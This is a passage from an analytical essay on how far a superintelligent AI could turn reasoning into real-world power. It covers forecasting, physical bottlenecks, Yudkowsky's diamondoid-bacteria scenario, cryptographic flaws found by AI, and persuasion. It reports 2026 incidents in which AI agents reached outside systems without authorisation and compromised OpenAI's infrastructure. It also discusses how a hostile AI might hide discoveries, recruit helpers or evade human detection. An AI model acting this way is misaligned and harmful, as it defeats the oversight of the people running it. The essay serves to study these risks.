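| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18 percent |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1 percent |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) | 0.3 percent |

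In the summer, individual professionals still took the top four places on a leaderboard that ranked everyone separately. They took six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The tournament is not an exact test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because its questions range far beyond geopolitics to topics such as petrol prices and car deliveries. So far the prediction has held, since AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them.

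### A ceiling or a passing moment

People and AI could have near-equal scores because both have come close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, or because AI is improving steadily and happened to draw level in 2026. The near-equal scores therefore don't show that AI has stopped improving.

The bots' progress seems to have slowed as they approached zero. They gained nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but only about one more by the summer. However, the slowdown covers a single season, and the last change was too small to be statistically significant.

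Other evidence suggests that AI forecasters could still improve. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds forecasting AI, reverses his view of a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He points out that the bots cannot read some web pages and sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident, all of which people can probably fix. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the AI did before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. More reasoning was therefore still helping, although none of these bots was among the ten best.

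Human forecasters are clearly not at the limit of what can be predicted about AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Bad luck could explain one such miss, but errors in the same direction every year are a bias that a better forecaster could correct.

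If there is a ceiling, the bots' score should stay near zero for several more seasons while AI keeps improving at other things, and new bots should stop beating old ones. Otherwise, the score should become positive and keep rising. One season would not be enough to tell. The width of the spring confidence interval implies that scores varied by about 18 points from question to question. To measure the average to within 2 points, Metaculus would need about 320 questions, more than three times as many as it used. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would remove the biggest weakness in its own comparison.

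De Neufville notes that the best human forecasters now use AI in their research. If AI improves and people copy its best ideas, the two could forecast equally well even if there is no ceiling on accuracy. A fair test would also need people working without AI, or with only the "simple automated tools" that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for.

Even an AI that forecast elections perfectly would not necessarily be good at planning. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that something will happen, while a planner needs to know what would happen if it took a given action. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts he talked to thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters.

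Questions about causes are even harder. If the Democrats won because the economy was already bad, a bad economy would follow their victory even though they hadn't caused it. The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the rest of the game differs. Nobody can do that with a real election, so an AI would struggle to learn which of its plans had worked and which had only been lucky.

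### Control without long-range prediction

A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses the example of weather to argue that chaos puts no useful limit on what a superintelligence could do. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead, so they handle bad weather mostly by preparing for whatever comes, such as by building roofs. An AI could likewise choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events, keep several options open and react as things happen.

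Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, a small bat at the bottom of the table, instead of trying to predict a dozen bounces. They then aim the ball at a ramp that scores points and brings it back. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* says that control usually means avoiding chaotic situations.

Reacting works even where avoidance is impossible. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, putting it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path. The next bounce would multiply that error by five, to half a millimetre, before the player corrected it again. The player would need to predict only one bounce at a time, and the error would never exceed half a millimetre, even after a thousand bounces. Without the nudges, the error would be as large as a disk after three or four bounces.

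*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if chaos prevented a superintelligence from outdoing people, it would also prevent people from outdoing other animals, since they live in the same chaotic world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chaos by itself makes people safe. But Heninger and Johnson claim only that chaos makes some abilities impossible and reduces the returns to intelligence in others, and the pinball calculation supports this.

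The reply weakens premise 2 in one way, because reacting requires continuing access. The pinball player has to see the ball and be able to touch it after every bounce. Another commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that someone who loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. An AI that could foresee everything might need only one message to set a plan going, but one that has to react needs a steady supply of information and some way to act on it. Each connection gives people a chance to notice what the AI is doing or cut it off.

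People also react, and they may be closer to events than the AI is. A much less intelligent opponent who sees each problem early and can correct it at once may undo the work of an AI that can intervene only occasionally. Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable by choosing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses by rolling a die will, on average, win as often as she loses, even against a superintelligence. A guard who picks his route the same way is just as hard to predict, though an AI with enough helpers could watch every route.

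How much an AI would need to predict or react also depends on what it wants. Running an economy to a detailed plan would take constant correction. Destruction can take less prediction, since someone can burn down a forest without knowing which tree will catch fire next.

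## Materials, experiments and time

An AI that reacts to events instead of foreseeing them still has to act in the physical world. Even a correct plan for a vaccine or a weapon requires materials, equipment and time, which thinking cannot supply. A bottleneck is an input like these that limits the result however much reasoning anyone adds. Premise 3, that the AI has or can get the means to carry out its plans, depends on how many bottlenecks a plan has and how long it takes to get past them.

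### How much being cleverer helps

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay that introduced his "country of geniuses", Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns to think about intelligence. A marginal return is the gain from one more unit of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, so once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots adds little. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

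He rejects two extreme answers. One is that a superior mind would solve every scientific and practical problem within days. The other is that it would add almost nothing, because progress depends on data and on society. He expects the truth to lie in between and to vary from field to field, and he lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a clever biologist, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
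- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator, though it could speed up the building.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what people will allow.
- The laws of physics set limits that nobody can get round.

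Amodei applies the list to biology and guesses that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thinks the returns to intelligence are high there because roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress, and a few researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each. Many of the discoveries also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

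The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks. In 2005, biologists worked out what the mysterious sequences did, partly by comparing them with virus genome databases, which held far less data in the 1980s. A genius in 1987 might have guessed their function but would have struggled to confirm it.

Amodei does not expect AI to speed up research a hundredfold, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times to learn things that nobody can deduce. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. The rates are similar, but one year is too short to run animal experiments one after another. He also thinks AI might help to double the human lifespan within five to ten years, though people might not know by then that it had worked, because confirming it directly would require somebody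 to live to 150.

### Two calculations

Computer engineers have a rule, known as Amdahl's law, for how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for physical steps, and an AI does the rest s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

In a ten-month project with three months of waiting, w = 0.3. An AI that thinks ten times faster finishes in 3.7 months, a speed-up of 2.7 times. One that thinks a hundred times faster finishes in just over three months. Even infinitely fast thinking leaves the three months of waiting, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times. A project could reach Amodei's tenfold speed-up only if waiting made up at most a tenth of the original time.

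The same calculation applies to MIRI's nation of scientists, who do two hundred years of work in a week. If 30 percent of that work consisted of physical steps done one after another at their normal speed, those steps alone would take 60 years.

MIRI answers that very good thinkers need fewer experiments. Under the formula, if better planning made half the physical steps unnecessary, the remaining steps would take 15 percent of the original total time, and the maximum speed-up would double to 6.7 times. Past a certain speed of thought, an AI gains much more by removing experiments than by thinking even faster.

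The second calculation concerns how much gets done. Let T be the amount of thinking and P the amount of physical work, and suppose that output Y is their harmonic mean:

Y = 2TP / (T + P)

If thinking (T) and physical work (P) both start at 1, so does output (Y). With ten times as much thinking and the same physical work, output rises to 20/11, or 1.82. With a hundred times as much thinking, it rises to 1.98. When T is very large, P hardly matters in the sum T + P, so Y approaches 2P, which means that even unlimited thinking can at most double output.

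The limit of two follows from the choice of formula. Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another, and for the harmonic mean it is 0.5. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements and unlimited thinking gives only a limited gain, but at 1 or above the gain is unlimited. Believers and sceptics could agree on the mathematics and still disagree about how often good thinking can replace physical work.

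### Evidence from programming

Programming is a useful test because AI has advanced furthest there and each stage of the work leaves a record. It needs almost no materials, so the slow stages mostly involve people's effort and attention. Evidence from programming shows what happens when only one input becomes abundant, but it does not measure how much laboratories or factories would slow an AI down.

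In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

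| Stage of the work | Autocomplete only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +50% |
| Releases of finished software | +10% | +30% |

The release figure includes nothing for agents that work alone, because they could not publish a release themselves.

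Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage delivered with human effort. If the previous stage delivers A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ measures how heavily a stage relies on what it receives. The autocomplete results fit best with σ at about 0.25 and θ at about 0.75. With those values, an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by 59 percent, but would raise releases, after all five later stages, by only about 9.5 percent. Autocomplete more than tripled the amount of code, which in the model raises releases by 9.1 percent, nearly all the gain that faster code-writing could bring.

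However, agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20 percent, twice the model's ceiling, because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. The ceiling applies only while people do the later stages unaided, and it rises whenever AI takes over part of one. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

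Another bottleneck comes after release. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of newly launched apps did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces studied. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have had no more time to find and try them.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a single software company whose chief technology officer called in June 2025 for output to double. Ten months later, the average programmer was submitting 44 code changes a month, up from 21. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which accounts for only part of the increase. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse, though many kinds of fault do not lead to a reversal.

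The company coped with the extra code partly by checking less of it by hand. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, but the share of changes reviewed by a person still fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human review limits the pace of work only as long as people require it, and some firms forbid it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that people must not review code.

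AI research also has slow stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate and computing power to become the important bottlenecks.

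According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), figures OpenAI published in November show that agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. They completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the figure for March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent.

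In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) answers "no", based on early evidence. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

A superintelligence would not need people to make those judgments, and a hostile AI would not need customers for its software or a colleague's approval of its code. These results are therefore a poor guide to what would delay a superintelligence. They are better evidence that making one stage of a job enormously faster can change the final result very little.

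### The dispute over molecular machines

In the harmonic-mean example, an AI with unlimited thinking has an output of 2P, twice its physical capacity, so its output grows exactly as fast as that capacity. Suppose its factories could build copies of themselves. Multiplying capacity a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, so it would take ten years if each copy took a year, or ten days if each took a day. Bacteria can copy themselves in twenty minutes. Anyone who could design machines that did the same could overcome most shortages of labour and equipment.

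Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence could do this quickly, starting with little more than an internet connection. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he describes one way it might happen. The AI designs proteins that will assemble themselves into tiny machines. It emails the DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the deliveries together. The resulting proteins form a simple factory, which builds tougher machines out of diamond-like carbon. These "diamondoid bacteria" run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world and get into people's blood, then all strike at the same time.

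Several arguments support him. Living cells prove that physics allows molecular machines that copy themselves, and algae do this with little more than sunlight, air, water and a few minerals. The engineer Eric Drexler calculated in his 1992 book *Nanosystems* that machines made of diamond-like carbon could also work. They could be much stronger than proteins, whose shape depends partly on weak forces between atoms. Companies already make DNA to order, so the AI would not need its own laboratory.

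Yudkowsky also recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, a problem that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved in 2020. He offers the diamondoid scenario as a minimum and expects a superintelligence to find something better, so a flaw in the scenario would not show that people were safe.

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* (2023), a physicist who writes as titotal examined the scientific basis for the scenario and found no established field of research on diamondoid bacteria. The nearest thing was diamond mechanosynthesis, an attempt to build diamond by pressing fragments of carbon into place with the tip of a microscope probe. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had simulated a set of tools for this, and Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham had funding to test the method experimentally.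 But nobody had used it to build even a simple machine part out of diamond. Titotal concluded that diamondoid machines were not a plausible threat in the near future and that even an advanced AI would need a long programme of laboratory research to make them.

The size of the job helps explain the lack of progress. A cube of diamond one thousandth of a millimetre across, about as big as a bacterium, contains roughly 176 billion atoms. A probe that placed one atom every second would take about 5,600 years to build it. A million probes could do it in two days, but someone would have to build the probes first.

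Yudkowsky's plan avoids this problem by starting with proteins, which assemble themselves in enormous numbers. The next step is harder, because no known protein builds diamond. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley raised a related objection in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003. Enzymes, the proteins that carry out chemical reactions in cells, need water, and Smalley argued that chemistry in water cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and would move reactive molecules into position mechanically. This may answer Smalley, but it does not explain how a beaker of proteins would build the first such factory.

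Human researchers' failure to achieve diamond mechanosynthesis is only weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail too, because few people have worked on it and they had little money. The lack of data is a more serious obstacle. AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures, which laboratories had spent decades working out. No similar dataset exists for tools that build diamond, so an AI would have to collect its own data or rely on theory.

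A superintelligence may not be able to predict how materials behave from theory alone. The equations of quantum mechanics describe how atoms behave, but an exact description of 300 particles, each with two possible states, can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations that work very well for many materials, and a superintelligence would probably find better ones. It would still need experiments to discover where they were wrong.

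The time needed therefore depends largely on how many versions would fail before one could copy itself. Suppose that ordering, mixing and testing a new version takes two weeks. If the third version works, the AI needs six weeks, and if the fiftieth works, it needs nearly two years. Testing many versions at once would reduce the number of rounds, but it would require more orders and more helpers, and give people more chances to ask questions.

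Once a machine could copy itself, its numbers would grow fast. If each machine weighed a trillionth of a gram and the number of machines doubled every day, a single machine would become a tonne of machines in about two months, given enough energy and raw material. People would have most of their opportunities to stop the project before the first machine copied itself, when there would be the least visible evidence of the project.

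Yudkowsky has good grounds for saying that molecular machines can copy themselves, but weaker grounds for saying that an AI could invent a new kind after hardly any experiments. Genewein and colleagues also caution that a superintelligence might not be able to reshape matter as it liked with nanobots. But an AI that wanted to do harm may not need this invention. It could start from a virus, which already copies itself inside living cells, and the doubts about diamond would then give people no protection.

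### Ways round a bottleneck

A common reply is that bottlenecks delay a superintelligence but do not stop it. Amodei largely agrees. He expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but thinks it will find more and more ways around them over time. For instance, researchers might use cells in a dish to learn what they now learn from live animals. The strength of this reply depends on why a step is slow.

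Better reasoning helps most when people are slow because they do not know what to try. A chemist who tests a thousand compounds might need to test only ten with a better theory. Simulation can help in the same way when scientists know the relevant laws and can calculate their effects, as engineers do when they test a wing's shape on a computer. It helps much less when facts are missing, because a simulated patient contains only biology that somebody has already measured.

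An AI that lacks human workers could use robots instead, but it would first have to get them. Making robots requires mining metal and building factories, and the AI would depend on people for every step that robots could not yet do. This bottleneck could disappear within a few years if companies build large numbers of robots for their own reasons.

Some waiting is very hard to avoid. A trial of a drug that slows ageing takes decades if researchers have to count deaths. An AI might find a change in the blood that predicts lifespan and measure that instead. It would then need evidence that the prediction held for people who took the drug, although blood samples that hospitals stored years ago might supply some.

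Other delays come from caution, and a hostile AI could ignore them. Amodei points out that many medical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Someone making a weapon does not have to show that it is safe or measure its side effects. But a hostile AI would have delays of its own, because it could not advertise for staff or order unusual equipment freely. It also could not run a full rehearsal, which would make its plan more likely to fail.

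The remaining suggestion is that an AI could improve itself until the constraints no longer mattered, since a better AI would do better research on AI and so produce a still better AI. If the first doubling of ability took a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, any number of doublings would take less than two years in total, and ability would in theory become infinite by the end of that time. Genewein and colleagues explain that such growth, called hyperbolic, normally slows down in the real world long before it reaches infinity, though nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI.

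A minimum delay for each doubling would stop growth from becoming infinite, but growth would still be fast. If every doubling needed at least one month for experiments and training, then after a little under two years growth would settle at one doubling a month, or a factor of about 4,000 a year. A fixed supply of an essential input is a bigger obstacle than a fixed delay because it can end growth.

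Computing power could be such an input. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of about 1.5, more spending about 2.5, and more efficient methods about 3. An AI that improved only its own software would directly speed up only the last of these. But if it made ten years of such improvements in one year, effective computing power would still grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Whether it could do that depends on how many experiments it would need, since testing new methods also takes computing power.

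The computers also have owners, who can cut back work on a model within days. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. In August it restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing they received for one kind of training fell by 59 percent within a week. Researchers shifted computing to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

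Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what it can do. He is right about problems where progress depends on the outside world. In the harmonic-mean example, a thousandfold improvement in T leaves the ceiling at 2P, and a smarter AI can raise the ceiling only by acquiring more physical capacity or finding a plan that needs less of it. Given time, it might well do either. The delay would help people only if they noticed what was happening and used the time to stop it.

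## Computer systems, where reasoning needs the least help

An AI that designs a vaccine has to wait for cells to grow, and one that designs a machine has to wait for a factory. An AI that wants to change what a computer does has much less to wait for, because it acts by sending information, which is also what its thinking produces. The difference is clear if we compare making a new water pump with making a new program:

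| Step | Water pump | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Think, calculate and draw | Think and write |
| Get materials | Order metal and motors | Nothing beyond a computer |
| Build the first one | Days or weeks in a workshop | Seconds or minutes |
| Test it | Run it for months to see what wears out | Often minutes |
| Make a million | A factory, and metal for every pump | Copy a file |
| Deliver | Lorries and fitters | A network connection |
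| Correct a mistake | Visit or recall every pump | Send out an update |

Designing a program takes thought, as designing a pump does, but building and testing it can be much faster. If each version of the pump takes two weeks to build and test, its designer gets through 26 versions a year. If each version of a program takes a minute, 26 versions take under half an hour, not counting the time spent thinking. Better or faster thinking therefore speeds up nearly the whole job. Software companies are also slowed down by human reviewers, whose approval an intruder doesn't need.

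Copying can also let one person's program affect computers worldwide. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, recalls that in 1988 Robert Morris, a 23-year-old student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Morris needed no factory, staff or money, and within a day the program was on about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time.

An AI loses some of this advantage when it tries to break into somebody else's system. It can practice attacks on its own copy of a common program, but it may not know how a particular hospital has set up its network, and each attempt on the real system may leave a record.

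### Locks made of mathematics

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, is the clearest case in which reasoning alone might give someone power over the world's infrastructure. According to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, it protects bank logins, calls and Wi-Fi, and helps keep hackers out of cars and power grids. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind common ciphers are hard. People trust these ciphers because experts have tried for decades to solve the problems and failed. Someone who found a quick solution might be able to read private messages, or forge the digital signatures that computers use to decide whose instructions to accept.

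How long it takes to break a cipher depends heavily on the mathematics. Suppose a cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible keys and an attacker can try a billion billion of them a second. Trying them all would take about 11 trillion years. A shortcut that reduced the work to 2¹²⁰ steps would still take 42 billion years, so it would interest only researchers. A shortcut that reduced it to 2⁶⁴ steps would let the attacker finish in 18 seconds on the same computer.

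AI has begun to find shortcuts for attacking cryptographic systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and found a new way to attack a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

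In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. Subtler results, like the one on AES, often need a human expert. Even when a computer has checked the proof, someone has to confirm that it proves the right statement. So the attacks that would do the most damage are also the ones an AI could most easily check by itself.

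### The December 2026 announcement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had discovered flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. The companies had told the US government, and they said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST designed to withstand quantum computers.

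Officials had already given a similar account. On December 2 the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, and two other government offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that, after a week of rumours and falling cryptocurrency prices, a US official told them people did not need to hoard food.

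Neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Soghoian (2026) collects the hints in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which was briefed, advised people to assume that the flaws affect RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main systems behind web encryption. A source that the security expert Bruce Schneier considers reliable told him that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but he noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Some would call the cipher in the invented example broken even though an attack would still take 42 billion years.

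Whatever the flaws are, secrecy is the main protection against them for now. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' cryptography research and proposed rules, including security clearances, for any research that continues.

This secrecy protects people only because the finders reported what they had found. A hostile AI would have kept quiet, and the secrecy would have helped it. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which is somewhat reassuring because defenders might also find whatever a hostile AI finds. But without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the first finder was ahead of the second.

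An attacker would also need to obtain encrypted messages before decrypting them, and to reach a machine before using a forged signature on it. Governments may already have such messages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later.

The lasting remedy is to replace the weak ciphers, but this takes time and does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI originally expected to take several years to replace their own, but now plan to finish by mid-2027. Soghoian warns that a rushed replacement could take down important systems.

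The discoveries did come at a convenient moment. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view from July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already moving to new ones. His argument assumes the new ciphers will last, but other research Anthropic published in November found theoretical weaknesses in two of them, though not serious enough for people to stop using them. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the best measure of readiness is how easily an organisation can swap one cipher for another.

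### A warning or a security failure

In 2026, AI agents being tested at leading companies reached outside systems without authorisation. People who work on AI safety mostly saw this as a failure of alignment. They expect such incidents to become more common and more harmful as agents grow more capable and learn to hide their reasoning. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the best-known incident as the kind of "warning shot" they had long worried about.

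Security specialists mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions and did not think AI had reached a new level of hacking ability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that people should welcome such accidents because they give everyone a chance to prepare for deliberate attacks.

Archer and Suhendra (2026) deny in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the agents were rebelling. They argue that today's models cannot reassess whether a plan still makes sense, so the incidents show how far AI is from general intelligence. They may be right about the cause, but a break-in can do the same damage whether or not the intruder understood what it was doing. Azhar likewise writes that the risk does not depend on whether AI models have a will or consciousness.

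An agent can have the wrong aims and also be badly guarded, so both main readings could be right. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that people can withhold power from AI, take a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026). They say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the best-known incident, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. They would put extra money into control before alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

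They now think that cyberattack has "unique properties that allow agents to carry it out autonomously", and that AI could soon give attackers an advantage over defenders. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they paid too little attention to how uneven its abilities are. But they describe the agents as "far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces", and take this as support for their view that AI's dangers will become visible before they become severe.

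They have good evidence that the harm was small. Azhar, who is more worried, also calls it limited in the best-known case. The evidence about hiding is weaker, because an agent that hid its traces well would not be among the known incidents. The incidents also show a problem with the main remedy they propose, limiting access, which works only if companies enforce the limits and the agents cannot get around them.

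### What still limits an intruder

Unlike a recipe for a poison, a software flaw stops being useful to attackers once people fix it, but somebody has to install the fix. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed through old weaknesses.

People who notice an intruder can cancel its passwords, disconnect the machines it has reached or switch off the computers it runs on. But detection can be slow. Perrigo writes that OpenAI's staff did not know for several days what their agents were doing. A company also cannot switch off a copy of the AI running on someone else's computer. Azhar expects the abilities of this year's strongest unreleased models to cost a tenth as much within a year or two, which would make such copies easier to run.

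Defenders can use AI to look for the same flaws. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the companies also said AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years. AI companies can give defenders a head start. When OpenAI announced the release of its Astra model, it said only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

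A head start helps most if defenders can fix nearly everything. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. The attacker has an even chance of finding each flaw that remains. If the defenders fix 90, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the other ten is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 50 percent. If the attacker must get through three separate barriers, each with one flaw left, the chance of getting through all three is 12.5 percent.

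Defenders can search their own systems openly, while an intruder has to avoid notice. But a superintelligent attacker might have better tools than the defenders, and they could not fix flaws that only the attacker could find.

### From computers to the things they run

How much an intruder gains by controlling a computer depends on what the computer controls. An intruder who wants a secret only has to read the file, and nobody can undo that. A bank balance is also information, but the bank can restore its records from a backup and a court can order the money's return.

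A machine can do only what its motors and valves allow. Someone who controlled a power station's computers might be able to shut the station down, but could not use them to replace a broken turbine. Engineers might also disconnect the computers and run some of the equipment by hand. Other equipment, like the army helicopters in Steckler's example, cannot be controlled this way because it does not depend on a network.

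Control of computers therefore gives an intruder more power to disrupt a city than to run it. Cutting off the city's electricity for a week could do terrible harm, but keeping the grid running for the intruder's own use would take fuel, spare parts and repair crews. An AI might need that grid itself. Intruders will be able to do more in the physical world as companies put more vehicles, robots and factories under remote control.

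An intruder can also affect the physical world through people who trust what they read on their screens. If it changes a warehouse's delivery list, drivers who don't know who wrote the list will probably take the goods to the wrong place until one of them calls the office to check.

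## Persuading people

An AI could break into a computer system and falsify a delivery list, so that drivers worked for it without knowing. It could also ask people for help. It has no hands, so it would need people to do much of what it wanted done in the physical world. Its power would therefore depend partly on how much it could influence them with words alone.

Persuasion can change someone's opinion, prompt a small act such as signing a petition, or get someone to do something harmful to themselves. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. As in their prediction about elections, they reason that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve. They also object to the usual tests. Some only ask people whether they believe a claim, which requires no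 sacrifice. Others let people give up a £20 bonus to charity, but many people give to charity anyway. Neither test shows that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

An AI that is good at changing opinions may not be good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, the conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign with their own name and email address (M = 0.197 in Dahl's terms). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

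Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI that needed helpers might therefore do better by looking for sympathisers than by trying to convert opponents.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Several of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, publishing their plans for each before collecting any data. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

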